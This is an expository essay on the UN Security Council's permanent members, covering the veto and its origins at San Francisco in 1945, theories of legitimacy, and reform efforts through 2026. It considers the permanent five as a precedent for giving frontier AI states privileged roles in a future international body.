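# The UN Security Council's permanent five as a precedent for a privileged club of frontier AI states

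## What permanent membership gives a state

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have held their seats since 1945, with no end date. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, elects the other ten (the E10) for two years at a time. Only the permanent members have a veto, which lets any one of them defeat a Council decision by voting against it. Most other UN members call the arrangement unfair but have tolerated it for more than eighty years.

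### What the Council can order

On matters of peace and security, the Security Council can give orders to UN members, while the General Assembly can only discuss and recommend. In Article 24 of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, members give the Council "primary responsibility" for these matters and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree "to accept and carry out" its decisions. The Charter also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

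Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council begins by determining that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). The Charter does not define these terms, so the Council decides what they cover. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting a country's trade, transport and communications links, or diplomatic relations. If it considers these measures inadequate, it may turn to military action under Article 42, even if it has not tried sanctions first. States can normally object to UN intervention in their domestic affairs, but not when the Council is enforcing a decision under this chapter.

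The scope of the duty to obey the Council was disputed until a case about Namibia, which South Africa governed and refused to leave. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence there illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings that implied otherwise. The International Court of Justice held in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* that Article 25 is not limited to enforcement under Chapter VII, as opponents of a duty to comply had argued, because it refers to the Council's decisions without any such limit. These decisions bind every UN member, including Council members that voted against them and states with no seat. The Court added that not every resolution is a decision in this sense. Whether one is depends on its wording, the debate behind it and the Charter articles the Council invoked.

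A state that objects to a Security Council decision has almost nowhere to challenge it. *UN Security Council*, an essay from E-International Relations, says that there is no appeal or judicial review, and that the Council has read "peace and security" broadly enough to include domestic policy on race, gender and human rights. The claim about judicial review is slightly too strong, since the International Court of Justice did examine in the Namibia case whether the Council had acted within the Charter, though it did so at the Council's request. A binding decision is also only a legal duty, and the Council has no army of its own to enforce it. South Africa stayed in Namibia for almost two decades after the Court's opinion.

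### How the Council votes

Each of the Security Council's fifteen members has one vote. Under Article 27, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it.

The UN Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which reads as though all five had to vote yes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reports that the future permanent members gave that impression at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Some early legal commentators agreed. In practice, the Council soon accepted that an abstention by a permanent member did not block a resolution. In April 1946 the Soviet representative, who disliked a resolution on Spain, remarked that a vote against would make its adoption impossible, and abstained. The Council declared the resolution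 adopted, and dozens of similar cases followed. When South Africa argued in the Namibia case that two abstentions by permanent members had invalidated a resolution, the International Court of Justice answered that a permanent member wishing to block has only to vote no. A resolution can even pass without a yes vote from any permanent member, as resolution 344, on a Middle East conference, did in December 1973: all ten elected members voted for it, four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

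A permanent member that dislikes a draft resolution, but not enough to be seen blocking it, can abstain without vetoing it. The veto only gives a member the power to block action. To pass a resolution, the five permanent members voting together still need four more votes, and a single permanent member needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four.

Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but a permanent member cannot veto them. In the early years members often argued over what was procedural, and sometimes voted on that question before voting on the matter itself. They now accept that procedural decisions include putting an item on the agenda, convening or suspending a meeting, inviting someone to speak, and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), by the monitoring organisation Security Council Report, counts 160 procedural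 votes between 1946 and 1991. Such votes then became rare because members settled most procedural questions by consensus beforehand. They picked up again in December 2014, when the Council voted to take up the situation in North Korea despite opposition from China and Russia. Of the twelve procedural proposals that members put to a vote between then and February 2020, six failed. A permanent member therefore cannot stop the Council from discussing a subject if nine members want to, but it can block any binding decision that might follow.

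Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and one paragraph of the Charter on regional arrangements. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member that has invaded its neighbour may veto sanctions against itself. The duty is weak even within Chapter VI, because the International Court of Justice held that it applies only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that certain Council members are parties to it.

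Permanent members never face election to the Security Council, because Article 23 of the UN Charter lists them by name. The list still includes "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". The General Assembly elects the other members by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Under Article 23, the Assembly must consider first a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also "equitable geographical distribution". Elected members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election.

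### A seat, a veto, and a veto over amendment

Permanent membership gives a state three privileges, which come from different articles of the UN Charter and have different effects. Diplomats and commentators tend to use "permanent membership" or "the veto" to mean all three.

One benefit of permanent membership is a seat with no fixed term, under Article 23 of the UN Charter. The state is present for every Council negotiation and has one of the fifteen votes.

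Article 27 also gives each permanent member a veto over Council decisions. The veto applies to much more than sanctions and the use of force. The General Assembly can admit, suspend or expel a UN member only on the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can prevent its own expulsion. It can also stop the Council from enforcing an International Court of Justice judgment against it.

The veto over amendment is the least familiar of the three. Under Chapter XVIII of the United Nations Charter (Articles 108 and 109), an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members and then ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members. A permanent member must vote no to block a Council resolution, since an abstention lets it through, but it can block an amendment by not ratifying it. Because each state ratifies under its own constitution,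 a permanent member's legislature could block an amendment that its government had voted for in the Assembly. Article 109 also provides for a general conference to review the Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, so no permanent member can prevent the meeting, but any amendment it recommends still needs ratification by all five.

Suppose a state wants to protect an ally from an arms embargo that twelve of the fifteen Council members support. With only a permanent seat, it can argue, work on the draft and vote against it, but it loses by twelve votes to three. With a veto attached to an ordinary two-year term, it can block the embargo until the term ends, after which the other members bring the draft back. With only a veto over Charter amendments, it cannot stop the embargo, but it can demand concessions whenever other states want to change the Charter.

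The permanent seat, the veto over Council decisions and the veto over Charter amendments are worth far more together than separately. The seat makes the Council veto available every year, and the amendment veto prevents other members from voting away either one. The amendment veto is probably the most important of the three in explaining why the arrangement has lasted, though it rarely makes the news. It cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not stop states from ignoring the Council or leaving the UN, yet very few have tried to leave.

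The delegates of 1945 already distinguished between permanent seats and the veto. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that many disliked naming a small group of permanent members, but the main dispute was over the veto. The smaller states eventually accepted it because the great powers would not have joined without it. The United Nations' *Voting System* page instead attributes the five's status to "their key roles in the establishment of the United Nations".

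### Legitimacy, and inequality written into law

People who argue about whether the Council is legitimate often mean different things by the word. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. From here on, "legitimacy" is used in the sociological sense. Whether the Council deserves that belief is a separate and harder question.

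Obedience alone does not show that a state believes the Council is legitimate. A state may carry out sanctions because it fears punishment or because they suit its interests. It treats the Council as legitimate when it sees a reason to comply that does not depend on liking the particular decision, much as a club member follows the rules without judging each one. Buchanan and Keohane argue that this kind of support may be more stable than support based on interest or fear, since interests shift and threats lose their force. They also insist that legitimacy requires less than justice does. A government can therefore think the veto unjust and still think the Council is entitled to decide, so a speech denouncing the P5 is not in itself evidence that the speaker rejects the Council's authority.

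A state can approve of how the Security Council makes decisions without approving of what it achieves, or the reverse. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, Binder and Heupel (2015) tried to measure both kinds of approval. They sorted the praise and criticism in the General Assembly's debates on the Council's annual reports from 1991 to 2009 by whether it concerned the Council's compliance with its legal mandate, its procedure or its performance. Criticism far outweighed praise on all three. States complained most about procedure, then about performance, and hardly discussed the legal mandate. Democracies, OECD members (mostly rich countries) and states then sitting on the Council were less critical than the rest. Binder and Heupel conclude that the Council has a legitimacy deficit but keeps a "rudimentary degree" of legitimacy.

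An annual report is an obvious occasion for complaints about working methods, and what an ambassador tells the Assembly need not be what moves a government when it decides whether to enforce an embargo. The distinction is still useful because a reform can raise one kind of approval while lowering the other. A larger Council, for example, might look fairer but agree on less. Scholars disagree about how common this is. Binder and Heupel report that some expect openness and accountability to hinder effective decisions, while others think that fair procedures win support and so make decisions easier to carry out.

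The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this arrangement "legalised hegemony". *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* restates the definition from an earlier book by Simpson, which describes a powerful elite of states whose superior status the minor powers recognise "as a political fact". That recognition gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and the members of the elite treat one another roughly as equals. Legalised hegemony requires more than the power to get one's way by threats. Weaker states must acknowledge the difference in rank, though they need not approve of it, and a legal text must turn it into rights. Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", but Article 23 gives five of those members permanent seats. Simpson (2004), in *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations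 Charter*, treats the San Francisco conference as an attempt to reconcile the two, which the weaker states reluctantly went along with.

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about what the law does in such an arrangement. *Power, Procedures and Periphery* contrasts two views. Ian Hurd, a political scientist, sees the Council as a legalised hegemony, or even an "imperial model". Larissa van den Herik, a lawyer, emphasises the law's capacity to contain raw power, within limits. The voting rule in Article 27 gives some support to each view. It gives five states a veto that no other state has, but each of them still needs nine votes to pass a resolution and can be blocked by any of the other four.

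The precedent comes up in discussions of AI because the developers of the most capable models are in very few countries, above all the United States and China. International rules for such models would have little effect without the consent of these frontier AI states, just as a peace organisation in 1945 would have had little effect without the great powers. Some proposals would therefore give frontier AI states the deciding votes in a new international body. The Security Council is the best-known case of states writing that kind of inequality into a treaty that nearly every other state then joined. A new treaty could copy only part of it, because a guaranteed seat, a veto over decisions and a veto over amendment can be granted separately. The treaty could either name the states that receive these privileges, as Article 23 of the UN Charter does, or set a test that a state has to meet.

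## San Francisco, 1945: why smaller states accepted the veto

Delegates from fifty states wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco between April and June 1945, and they argued about the veto more than anything else. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had already spent months negotiating the rule among themselves. Most of the other delegations disliked it, but after weeks of debate they failed to change it and signed the Charter.

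### What the great powers were correcting

Every member of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a veto, because almost every decision in its Council and Assembly needed the agreement of all the members present. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to fifteen members with a veto in the Council and fifty-eight in the Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League.

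The League also lacked the United States. President Wilson had proposed the organisation, but the Senate refused to ratify its Covenant. Article X committed every member to protecting the others' territory against attack, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that this took the power to declare war away from Congress. A veto in the League Council did not resolve that objection, because the Covenant imposed the duty without a vote.

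Allied leaders wanted fewer vetoes than the League had, so that the new body could act, but they also wanted terms that the strongest states would accept, including the Soviet Union as well as the United States. The League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Stalin still cited the expulsion when he insisted on a broad veto.

James shows that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, although popular accounts often describe it as Stalin's invention. They disagreed on the narrower question of whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Americans, British and Chinese thought it should. The Soviet government, which expected to be isolated on the Council, refused. The United States had less reason to worry, since it could probably find enough friendly votes to protect itself without a veto. The four powers discussed the question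 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944, but failed to settle it, and the proposals they published left the voting rule blank.

American opinion then moved towards the Soviet position. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried about the United States having no vote if a quarrel with Mexico came before the Council. He reached a compromise with Churchill and Stalin at Yalta the following month. Under the Yalta formula, any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide a procedural matter. Every other decision needed seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully, but could vote on enforcement. The invitations to the San Francisco conference, sent on 5 March, included the full text of the formula.

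France might have led the opposition to the veto. According to James, its government at first signalled that it would decline a permanent seat, and it had some hope of speaking for the smaller states, but it changed its mind before the conference opened. One French diplomat advised Paris that a veto could keep the Council "from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

### The objections

The most general complaint was that the four powers had promised in 1943 an organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of peace-loving states, but were now proposing one that gave five states powers no other state had. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) also recounts some delegations' fear that naming the permanent members in the Charter would leave the UN unable to adapt when power shifted.

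Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, made a narrower argument that was harder to answer. He was reluctantly prepared to let a great power veto the use of force, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but saw no reason for a veto over attempts to settle a dispute peacefully. In San Francisco he accepted a veto "in a shooting-match" but objected to one "on a talking match". *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Ben Chifley, Australia's acting prime minister, explains that the formula would let one great power with no part in a dispute block a peaceful settlement that the other ten Council members and all the parties wanted.

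Forde and Evatt also wrote in the cable that the great powers held their veto "in perpetuity" because they could veto amendments to the Charter.

When the committee on the Council's structure debated peaceful settlement in May, fourteen other states supported Australia, including Canada, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines. Only the four sponsors of the conference and five other states spoke against. South Africa said it would vote for the Yalta formula to keep the great powers united rather than on its merits. France took the same position, although it had proposed its own amendments to narrow the veto.

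### The four-power statement

On 22 May the smaller states on a drafting subcommittee gave the sponsors twenty-three written questions about how far the veto extended. The questions exposed a split among the sponsors. The Americans had assumed the Council could discuss a dispute without unanimity, but Soviet foreign minister Molotov announced that it could not. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

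The next day, the four sponsors issued a joint statement, which the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* reprints in full. The statement confirmed that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute or hearing the parties, but that any further step, including an investigation or a recommendation, was open to a veto. The sponsors argued that such steps could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. Once the Council had investigated and found a danger to peace, it might have to act, so a state that would have to help enforce the outcome needed a say from the start.

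The sponsors also denied that they were claiming anything new. They argued that permanent members of the League Council had always had a veto, and that the Yalta formula merely took it away from the other members. The five also could not run the Council alone, because they needed at least two other votes, and any five elected members acting together could block a decision. The sponsors' main argument was that the permanent members, given their responsibilities, could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

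That is a good argument for letting a great power stay out of an operation it opposes. Letting that power stop everyone else requires the further premise that a UN force acting against its wishes might end up fighting it, which was a reasonable fear in 1945. Neither point explains why a great power should be able to block mediation between two other states. The chain-of-events argument was meant to justify this, but it would also justify a veto over discussion, since discussion can be the first step towards enforcement too. The sponsors had just agreed to exempt discussion from the veto.

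Question 19 was who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The sponsors answered that the Council would, and that the veto would apply to that decision too. This widened the veto, which the smaller states had asked to limit. The conference never adopted the sponsors' answer as the official interpretation of the Charter.

### The votes

Evatt kept pressing, and Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation lost patience. By his own account, Connally told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion, James reports, Connally said the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

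The committee voted on the Australian amendment, which would have freed peaceful settlement from the veto, in the early hours of 13 June. Evatt cabled the result home within minutes (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945): ten in favour, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba supported the amendment. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although all three had said they agreed with Australia. Evatt took the result as evidence that the conference generally shared the Australian view. That reading is generous given the two-to-one defeat, but the abstentions show that many governments were unwilling to vote for what they had argued for a month earlier.

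The committee approved the Yalta formula itself by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against.

Under the conference's rules, substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority of the delegations voting. If the fifteen delegations that abstained on the formula had voted no, it would have failed by thirty votes to seventeen, two short of the required majority. The Australian amendment would have failed even if every delegation that abstained or was absent had voted for it, because it would have had only thirty votes out of fifty. The smaller states could therefore have rejected the sponsors' rule, but they could not have replaced it with their own unless some of the sponsors' supporters had changed sides.

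### What the smaller states consented to

Most smaller states would have preferred a Charter with a narrower veto, but the great powers told them that the only alternative to the Yalta formula was no organisation at all. A government that believed this, and thought a flawed UN better than none, had good reason to abstain or vote yes whatever it thought of the rule. Its vote shows how it ranked those two outcomes, not that it considered the terms fair.

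The great powers' threat to walk away was probably real for the veto as such. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without one would have passed the Senate, which approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. James considers three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the minimum for any UN to exist. It is much less clear that the great powers would have walked away over the veto on peaceful settlement. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, had told the committee in May that in his personal opinion the veto did not cover investigations, and the Soviet government had dropped its claim to a veto on discussion as soon as Stalin was asked. The smaller states never tested the threat on this narrower point. James also cites a suggestion by Charles Webster, a British participant, that their many attacks on the veto may have made the great powers more determined to keep it.

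The great powers pressed smaller states to accept the veto by threatening to stay out of the UN, which any state is entitled to do. They did not threaten to attack anyone who voted no. Still, one view is that consent given under such pressure counts for nothing, and Francis Wilcox, an American official who wrote about the conference soon afterwards, called the outcome a "shot-gun wedding". The smaller states had more to lose. Without a UN, the great powers would still have had their armies and each other, as Connally pointed out, while the smaller states would have lost the only forum in which they had a vote. This difference in power explains why the terms were so unequal.

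The evidence is better for legitimacy in the sociological sense. In an early General Assembly debate, a New Zealand delegate said that the country had accepted the Charter under pressure and would abide by it. The delegate also called the permanent veto over amendment folly and promised to vote for any proposal to remove it, even a hopeless one. This is close to the attitude Buchanan and Keohane describe, in which a government treats rules as binding while thinking them unjust. New Zealand was one of the veto's strongest critics, so its attitude suggests that even governments strongly opposed to the veto could accept the rules as binding, though one delegate's speech cannot show how common this was.

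The consent of 1945 also covers only the states that gave it. The UN had 51 original members and now has 193. Many of the states that joined later were colonies in 1945 and had no delegation in San Francisco. The voting rule was already fixed when they joined. Applying for membership was a form of consent too, but unlike the fifteen delegations that abstained, these states never had the chance to reject the rule.

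### The review conference that has never met

The smaller states did obtain a promise that the Charter could be reconsidered. Several delegations said the voting rule would be easier to accept if a later conference could revise it, and they hoped the permanent members would have no veto over the revision. The sponsors offered a conference but kept their veto over any amendment it proposed. Their first draft required a three-quarters vote of the General Assembly to call the conference. The delegates lowered this to two thirds, together with any seven members of the Security Council, and the provision became Article 109. Time's 1945 report *This Is It* described it as the best the small nations could get.

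They also secured a provision that if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly would then be enough to call it, again with seven Council votes.

A less well-known concession allowed members to withdraw in some circumstances. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the conference adopted a declaration, which the United Nations history also reprints, accepting that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights without its agreement, or if an amendment won the necessary majority but then failed for lack of ratification. A state could therefore cite a great power's refusal to ratify as grounds for leaving. Smaller states could escape the "perpetuity" that Evatt complained of, but only by leaving the UN altogether.

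The tenth session opened in 1955. In the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, American officials expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but they noted doubts about the timing among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and "neutralist" members. The debate confirmed their assessment. In the United Nations record, the delegate of Iraq, a co-sponsor of the resolution, said the country had called for a review every year for five years. Another delegate, whose speech the United Nations published in French, imagined seventy-eight delegations of lawyers going through 111 articles word by word, asked what use it would be, and pointed to the paragraph of Article 109 on ratification.

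On 21 November the Assembly decided that a conference should take place at an appropriate time, but it set no date and appointed a committee of all the members to consider when and how to hold it. The United Nations table of that session's resolutions lists the vote as 43 to 6, with 9 abstentions. The easier threshold made no difference, because the UN then had sixty members and 43 votes would have met the ordinary two-thirds requirement. A firm date might have cost the resolution votes, which is presumably why the sponsors left it out. The committee kept reporting until 1967 without producing a conference.

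No review conference has met since. The few amendments to the Charter have all gone through the ordinary procedure in Article 108. Campaigners have petitioned and lobbied governments for a conference over the years, and the Article 109 Coalition is doing so now. Calling one requires 129 of the 193 votes in the Assembly and nine in the Council. A conference may not change the veto, which Security Council Report expects to survive in its current form for the foreseeable future. The best case for holding one anyway is political, because five governments that now block reform quietly would have to publicly refuse a text that two thirds of the world's states had approved.

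Article 109 required members to consider a review of the Charter once, in 1955, but the permanent members lost nothing if the others postponed it. Postponing was the easiest choice for a government that wanted reform but doubted the timing, and the Charter did not require members to consider the question again. A clause ending the privileges unless members renewed them would have forced the permanent members to seek votes to keep them.

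The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers, came closer to having a lapse clause. Its members had to meet after twenty-five years and decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons used that decision to obtain new disarmament commitments, then agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, which ended their leverage. A lapse clause is also riskier than a review conference, because a failed renewal could end the whole arrangement. The great powers of 1945 would almost certainly have refused one for the veto. They could accept Article 109 because they would keep their position if nobody acted, and even if every other member tried to change it.

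## Enlarging the Council: one success in 1965 and the failures since 1992

UN members have enlarged the Security Council only once. An amendment that took effect in 1965 raised the number of elected seats from six to ten and left the permanent members and their veto unchanged. Governments have been trying to enlarge the Council again since 1992. Most of their plans include new permanent seats, and none has won the two-thirds majority that an amendment needs in the General Assembly.

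### Four more elected seats

Between 1945 and 1965 the UN grew from 51 members to 114, mostly because European colonies became independent. The number of African and Asian members rose from 13 to 61, according to President Johnson's message to the Senate, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). These states had two of the Council's six elected seats and shared a third with Eastern Europe. Seats were so scarce that states split terms. In December 1964 the Assembly gave Jordan the first year of a two-year term and Mali the second. According to a United Nations account of the session, both would serve two full years if the Council was enlarged in time.

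The UN General Assembly had already voted for that enlargement on 17 December 1963. *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council*, its resolution, called the Council's composition "inequitable and unbalanced". It added four elected seats and raised the majority for a decision from seven votes to nine. Africa and Asia would have five of the ten elected seats, Latin America two, Western Europe and "other States" two, and Eastern Europe one. The total number of seats and the new majority went into the Charter, but the regional shares are only in the resolution, so the Assembly can change them without ratification.

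An amendment needed the votes of two thirds of the membership, or 76 states, and the African and Asian states were at least fifteen short. Their proposal took no seats from any region. Africa and Asia gained two and a half seats, Western Europe gained one, Eastern Europe gained half a seat and Latin America kept its two. Latin American governments also had reason to fear the alternative, a new division of the existing six seats. The African and Asian groups promised to respect the Latin American seats at the next session even if the ratifications were not complete by then. They had also agreed to take three seats for Africa and two for Asia, and their chairmen announced this split before the committee voted, as the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) records.

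The Assembly adopted the amendment by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote for it. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all five permanent members ratified it. A United Nations (1966) protocol confirms that the amendment took effect on 31 August 1965, one day before the Assembly's deadline.

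### Why the permanent members ratified

The Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, told the Assembly that his government wanted more seats for Africa and Asia and had no objection in principle to a larger Council. But he argued that an amendment needed the approval of all five permanent members, and that the Western powers were keeping the People's Republic of China out of its seat.

Beijing still had no seat in 1965, but the Soviet Union became the first permanent member to ratify. In March, a British minister told Parliament that 61 states had ratified, including the Soviet Union, and that Britain intended to follow (UK Parliament, 1965). The Soviet Union most likely changed its position because refusing would have been politically damaging. Fedorenko had spent much of his speech presenting it as the ally of newly independent states. Withholding ratification would then have denied those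 states something they had already won with 97 votes.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that the United States had abstained because the agreement on numbers came too late and too suddenly for proper study. Johnson then urged the Senate to ratify, arguing that the Council had to reflect a membership that had more than doubled, that adding seats would end the quarrels over the few available, and that the amendment protected the permanent members' basic interests because "the veto provision is maintained". France's motives are less clear, but it faced a similar choice. Refusal would have angered more than half of the UN, including many former French colonies, without protecting any French privilege.

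The five gave up some voting power, since they now needed the votes of four elected members for a majority instead of two. They kept the veto, which mattered more to them.

Decolonisation therefore supplied the votes for enlargement, and the African and Asian states kept those votes together by agreeing among themselves before approaching anyone else. They also asked for elected seats, which are easier to share than permanent ones because every state in a region can hope for a turn. All 61 African and Asian members thus stood to gain from five more elected seats. By contrast, a permanent seat for India would offer Pakistan nothing, and Pakistan has good reason to fear it.

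### The Razali plan

India and other non-aligned states asked for four more elected seats in 1979, but the Assembly postponed the item year after year without a vote. The Assembly returned to the question in December 1992, when the Cold War had ended and the Council was suddenly busy. The UN had about 180 members by then. Japan and Germany had become the largest contributors to its budget after the United States, and both wanted permanent seats. In 1993 the Assembly set up a working group that was open to every member and worked by consensus, but its members did not reach agreement.

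Razali Ismail, the Malaysian president of the General Assembly, tried to get round this in March 1997. His plan would have added five permanent members without a veto and four elected members, for a Council of twenty-four. Two of the new permanent seats would have gone to industrialised states and one each to Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

Razali also split the decision into stages. The Assembly would first adopt a framework resolution creating the seats, then choose the states to fill them, and finally vote on a Charter amendment. This order let a government vote for an African seat before it knew which African state would get it. Supporters of the plan also thought that only the last stage needed the two thirds of all members that Article 108 requires for an amendment. The earlier stages would then need only two thirds of the members present and voting, the Assembly's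 normal majority for important questions.

The opponents of Razali's plan, led by Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt, called themselves the Coffee Club and later became Uniting for Consensus. They argued that settling the substance of an amendment should take at least as many votes as the amendment itself. The plan never came to a vote. In November 1998 the Assembly accepted the opponents' argument in resolution 53/30, which committed it not to adopt any resolution or decision on enlarging the Council without the votes of two thirds of all Assembly members.

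Under resolution 53/30, a proposal needs the votes of 129 of today's 193 members, however many take part, so abstaining hurts it as much as voting no. If 53 members abstained or stayed away, the ordinary rule would require only 94 of the remaining 140 votes. Many small states would rather not choose between two larger neighbours, and their abstentions now help keep the Council as it is.

### The plans of 2005

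The next serious attempt began with the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of former officials whom Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to review the UN's security work. In December 2004 the panel offered two models because its members could not agree on one. Annan put both to governments in March 2005 and asked them to choose before a summit that September, by consensus if possible and by a vote if not.

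Three groups of states then wrote drafts. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, support one another's bids for permanent seats, and their draft also included two seats for Africa. The African Union had agreed in March, in the Ezulwini Consensus, to demand at least two permanent seats for Africa "with all the prerogatives and privileges" of the present ones, including the veto, and five elected seats. The third group, Uniting for Consensus, wanted no new permanent members.

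| Plan | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members | New elected seats | Size of Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's Model A | 6 | No | 3 | 24 |
| Panel's Model B | 0 | None to decide | 8 renewable four-year seats and 1 two-year seat | 24 |
| G4 | 6 | Not used before a review after 15 years | 4 | 25 |
| African Union | 6 | Yes, at once | 5 | 26 |
| Uniting for Consensus | 0 | None to decide | 10 | 25 |

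The G4 and African drafts were similar. Both added six permanent members, two of them African, and they differed by one elected seat and on when the new permanent members would get the veto. Adoption required 128 of the UN's 191 members, and the G4 had little chance of reaching that number without Africa's 53 votes. Foreign ministers from the two groups nearly agreed on a joint text in London in July. On 4 August, at a summit in Addis Ababa, African heads of state refused to drop their demand for the veto. They refused partly on principle, but they also had not decided which two states would take the seats, and Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa each hoped for one.

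Some permanent members also worked against the G4. Britain and France supported it, but China was determined to keep Japan out, and the United States, which wanted a seat for Japan, disliked the size of the package. In early August the Chinese ambassador said that he and his American counterpart, John Bolton, had agreed to work together to defeat the draft. It is hard to say how many votes they changed, but the G4 had lost its best chance of a majority in Addis Ababa anyway. The sponsors of all three drafts let them lapse without a vote, and the September summit merely declared its support for "early reform".

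### Negotiations without a text

In September 2008 the Assembly decided to begin intergovernmental negotiations, in which delegates were to seek a solution with the "widest possible political acceptance" (decision 62/557, summarised in the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*). The talks opened in 2009 and cover five "clusters" of questions: the categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the size and working methods of the Council, and its relations with the Assembly. At the end of each session, the Assembly carries the talks over to the next.

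Delegates have spent much of the time arguing about whether to work from a draft. The G4 and its supporters want text-based negotiations, in which delegations edit one draft amendment until they can vote on it. Uniting for Consensus has replied that a text written before members agree on the basics would favour one side. In 2015 the chair circulated a document assembling members' proposals under the five headings, but the United States, Russia, China and Uniting for Consensus preferred to set out their views in separate letters. The document has remained a reference paper since.

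The talks became more concrete in the 2022–23 session, when the co-chairs began asking for complete models of a reformed Council. Tareq AlBanai, Kuwait's ambassador and one of the co-chairs, regards this as a turning point. *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* (AlBanai 2026) lists models from the G4, Uniting for Consensus, Liechtenstein, Mexico, the Caribbean states and the L.69, a group of developing countries that wants more permanent and non-permanent seats.

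In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, in which they promised to redress the historical injustice to Africa as a priority and asked negotiators to work towards a "consolidated model" based on the models members had submitted. Ten days earlier, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had announced that the United States would support two permanent seats for African states, without a veto, and a new elected seat for small island states. This was more than the United States had offered Africa before, and it would have given two African states a permanent vote and a place in every negotiation. But the African Union had refused permanent seats without a veto since 2005.

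### The positions in 2026

Between January and June 2026 the negotiators held six rounds of meetings. The two main camps began the year with the same positions they had held in 2005, as the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the February meeting shows. Japan, speaking for the G4, said that a majority of members favoured more permanent and more elected seats. It complained that the co-chairs gave every position equal weight and acted as though each step required consensus.

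Speaking for Uniting for Consensus, Italy replied that adding elected seats was the only proposal with broad support. The group would let some members serve terms of three to five years and stand for immediate re-election, because members seeking re-election have a reason to listen to the countries that elect them. Italy pointed out that 59 countries had never served on the Council. It also noted a division among supporters of new permanent seats, some of whom want seats for named states while others want seats that belong to a region.

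The African Group took the regional view. African heads of state had just endorsed a detailed model, which the co-chairs circulated in April. The model keeps the seat numbers of the Ezulwini Consensus and lets the African Union pick the states that would hold Africa's seats, subject to election by the General Assembly. The Arab Group asked for a permanent Arab seat. Ten of its twenty-two members are African, so a dispute between the two groups over seats would divide the African vote.

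AlBanai and his Dutch co-chair, Lise Gregoire-van Haaren, proposed fixed regional seats as a compromise. In a version AlBanai described in March, six or seven new seats would be assigned to regions, and the Assembly would elect states to fill them for long terms, with up to two re-elections. These members would have the same powers as the permanent five, including the veto, in a Council of about twenty-two. Because the permanent seats would belong to regions rather than particular states, the proposal might satisfy a government whose main fear is a neighbour's promotion.

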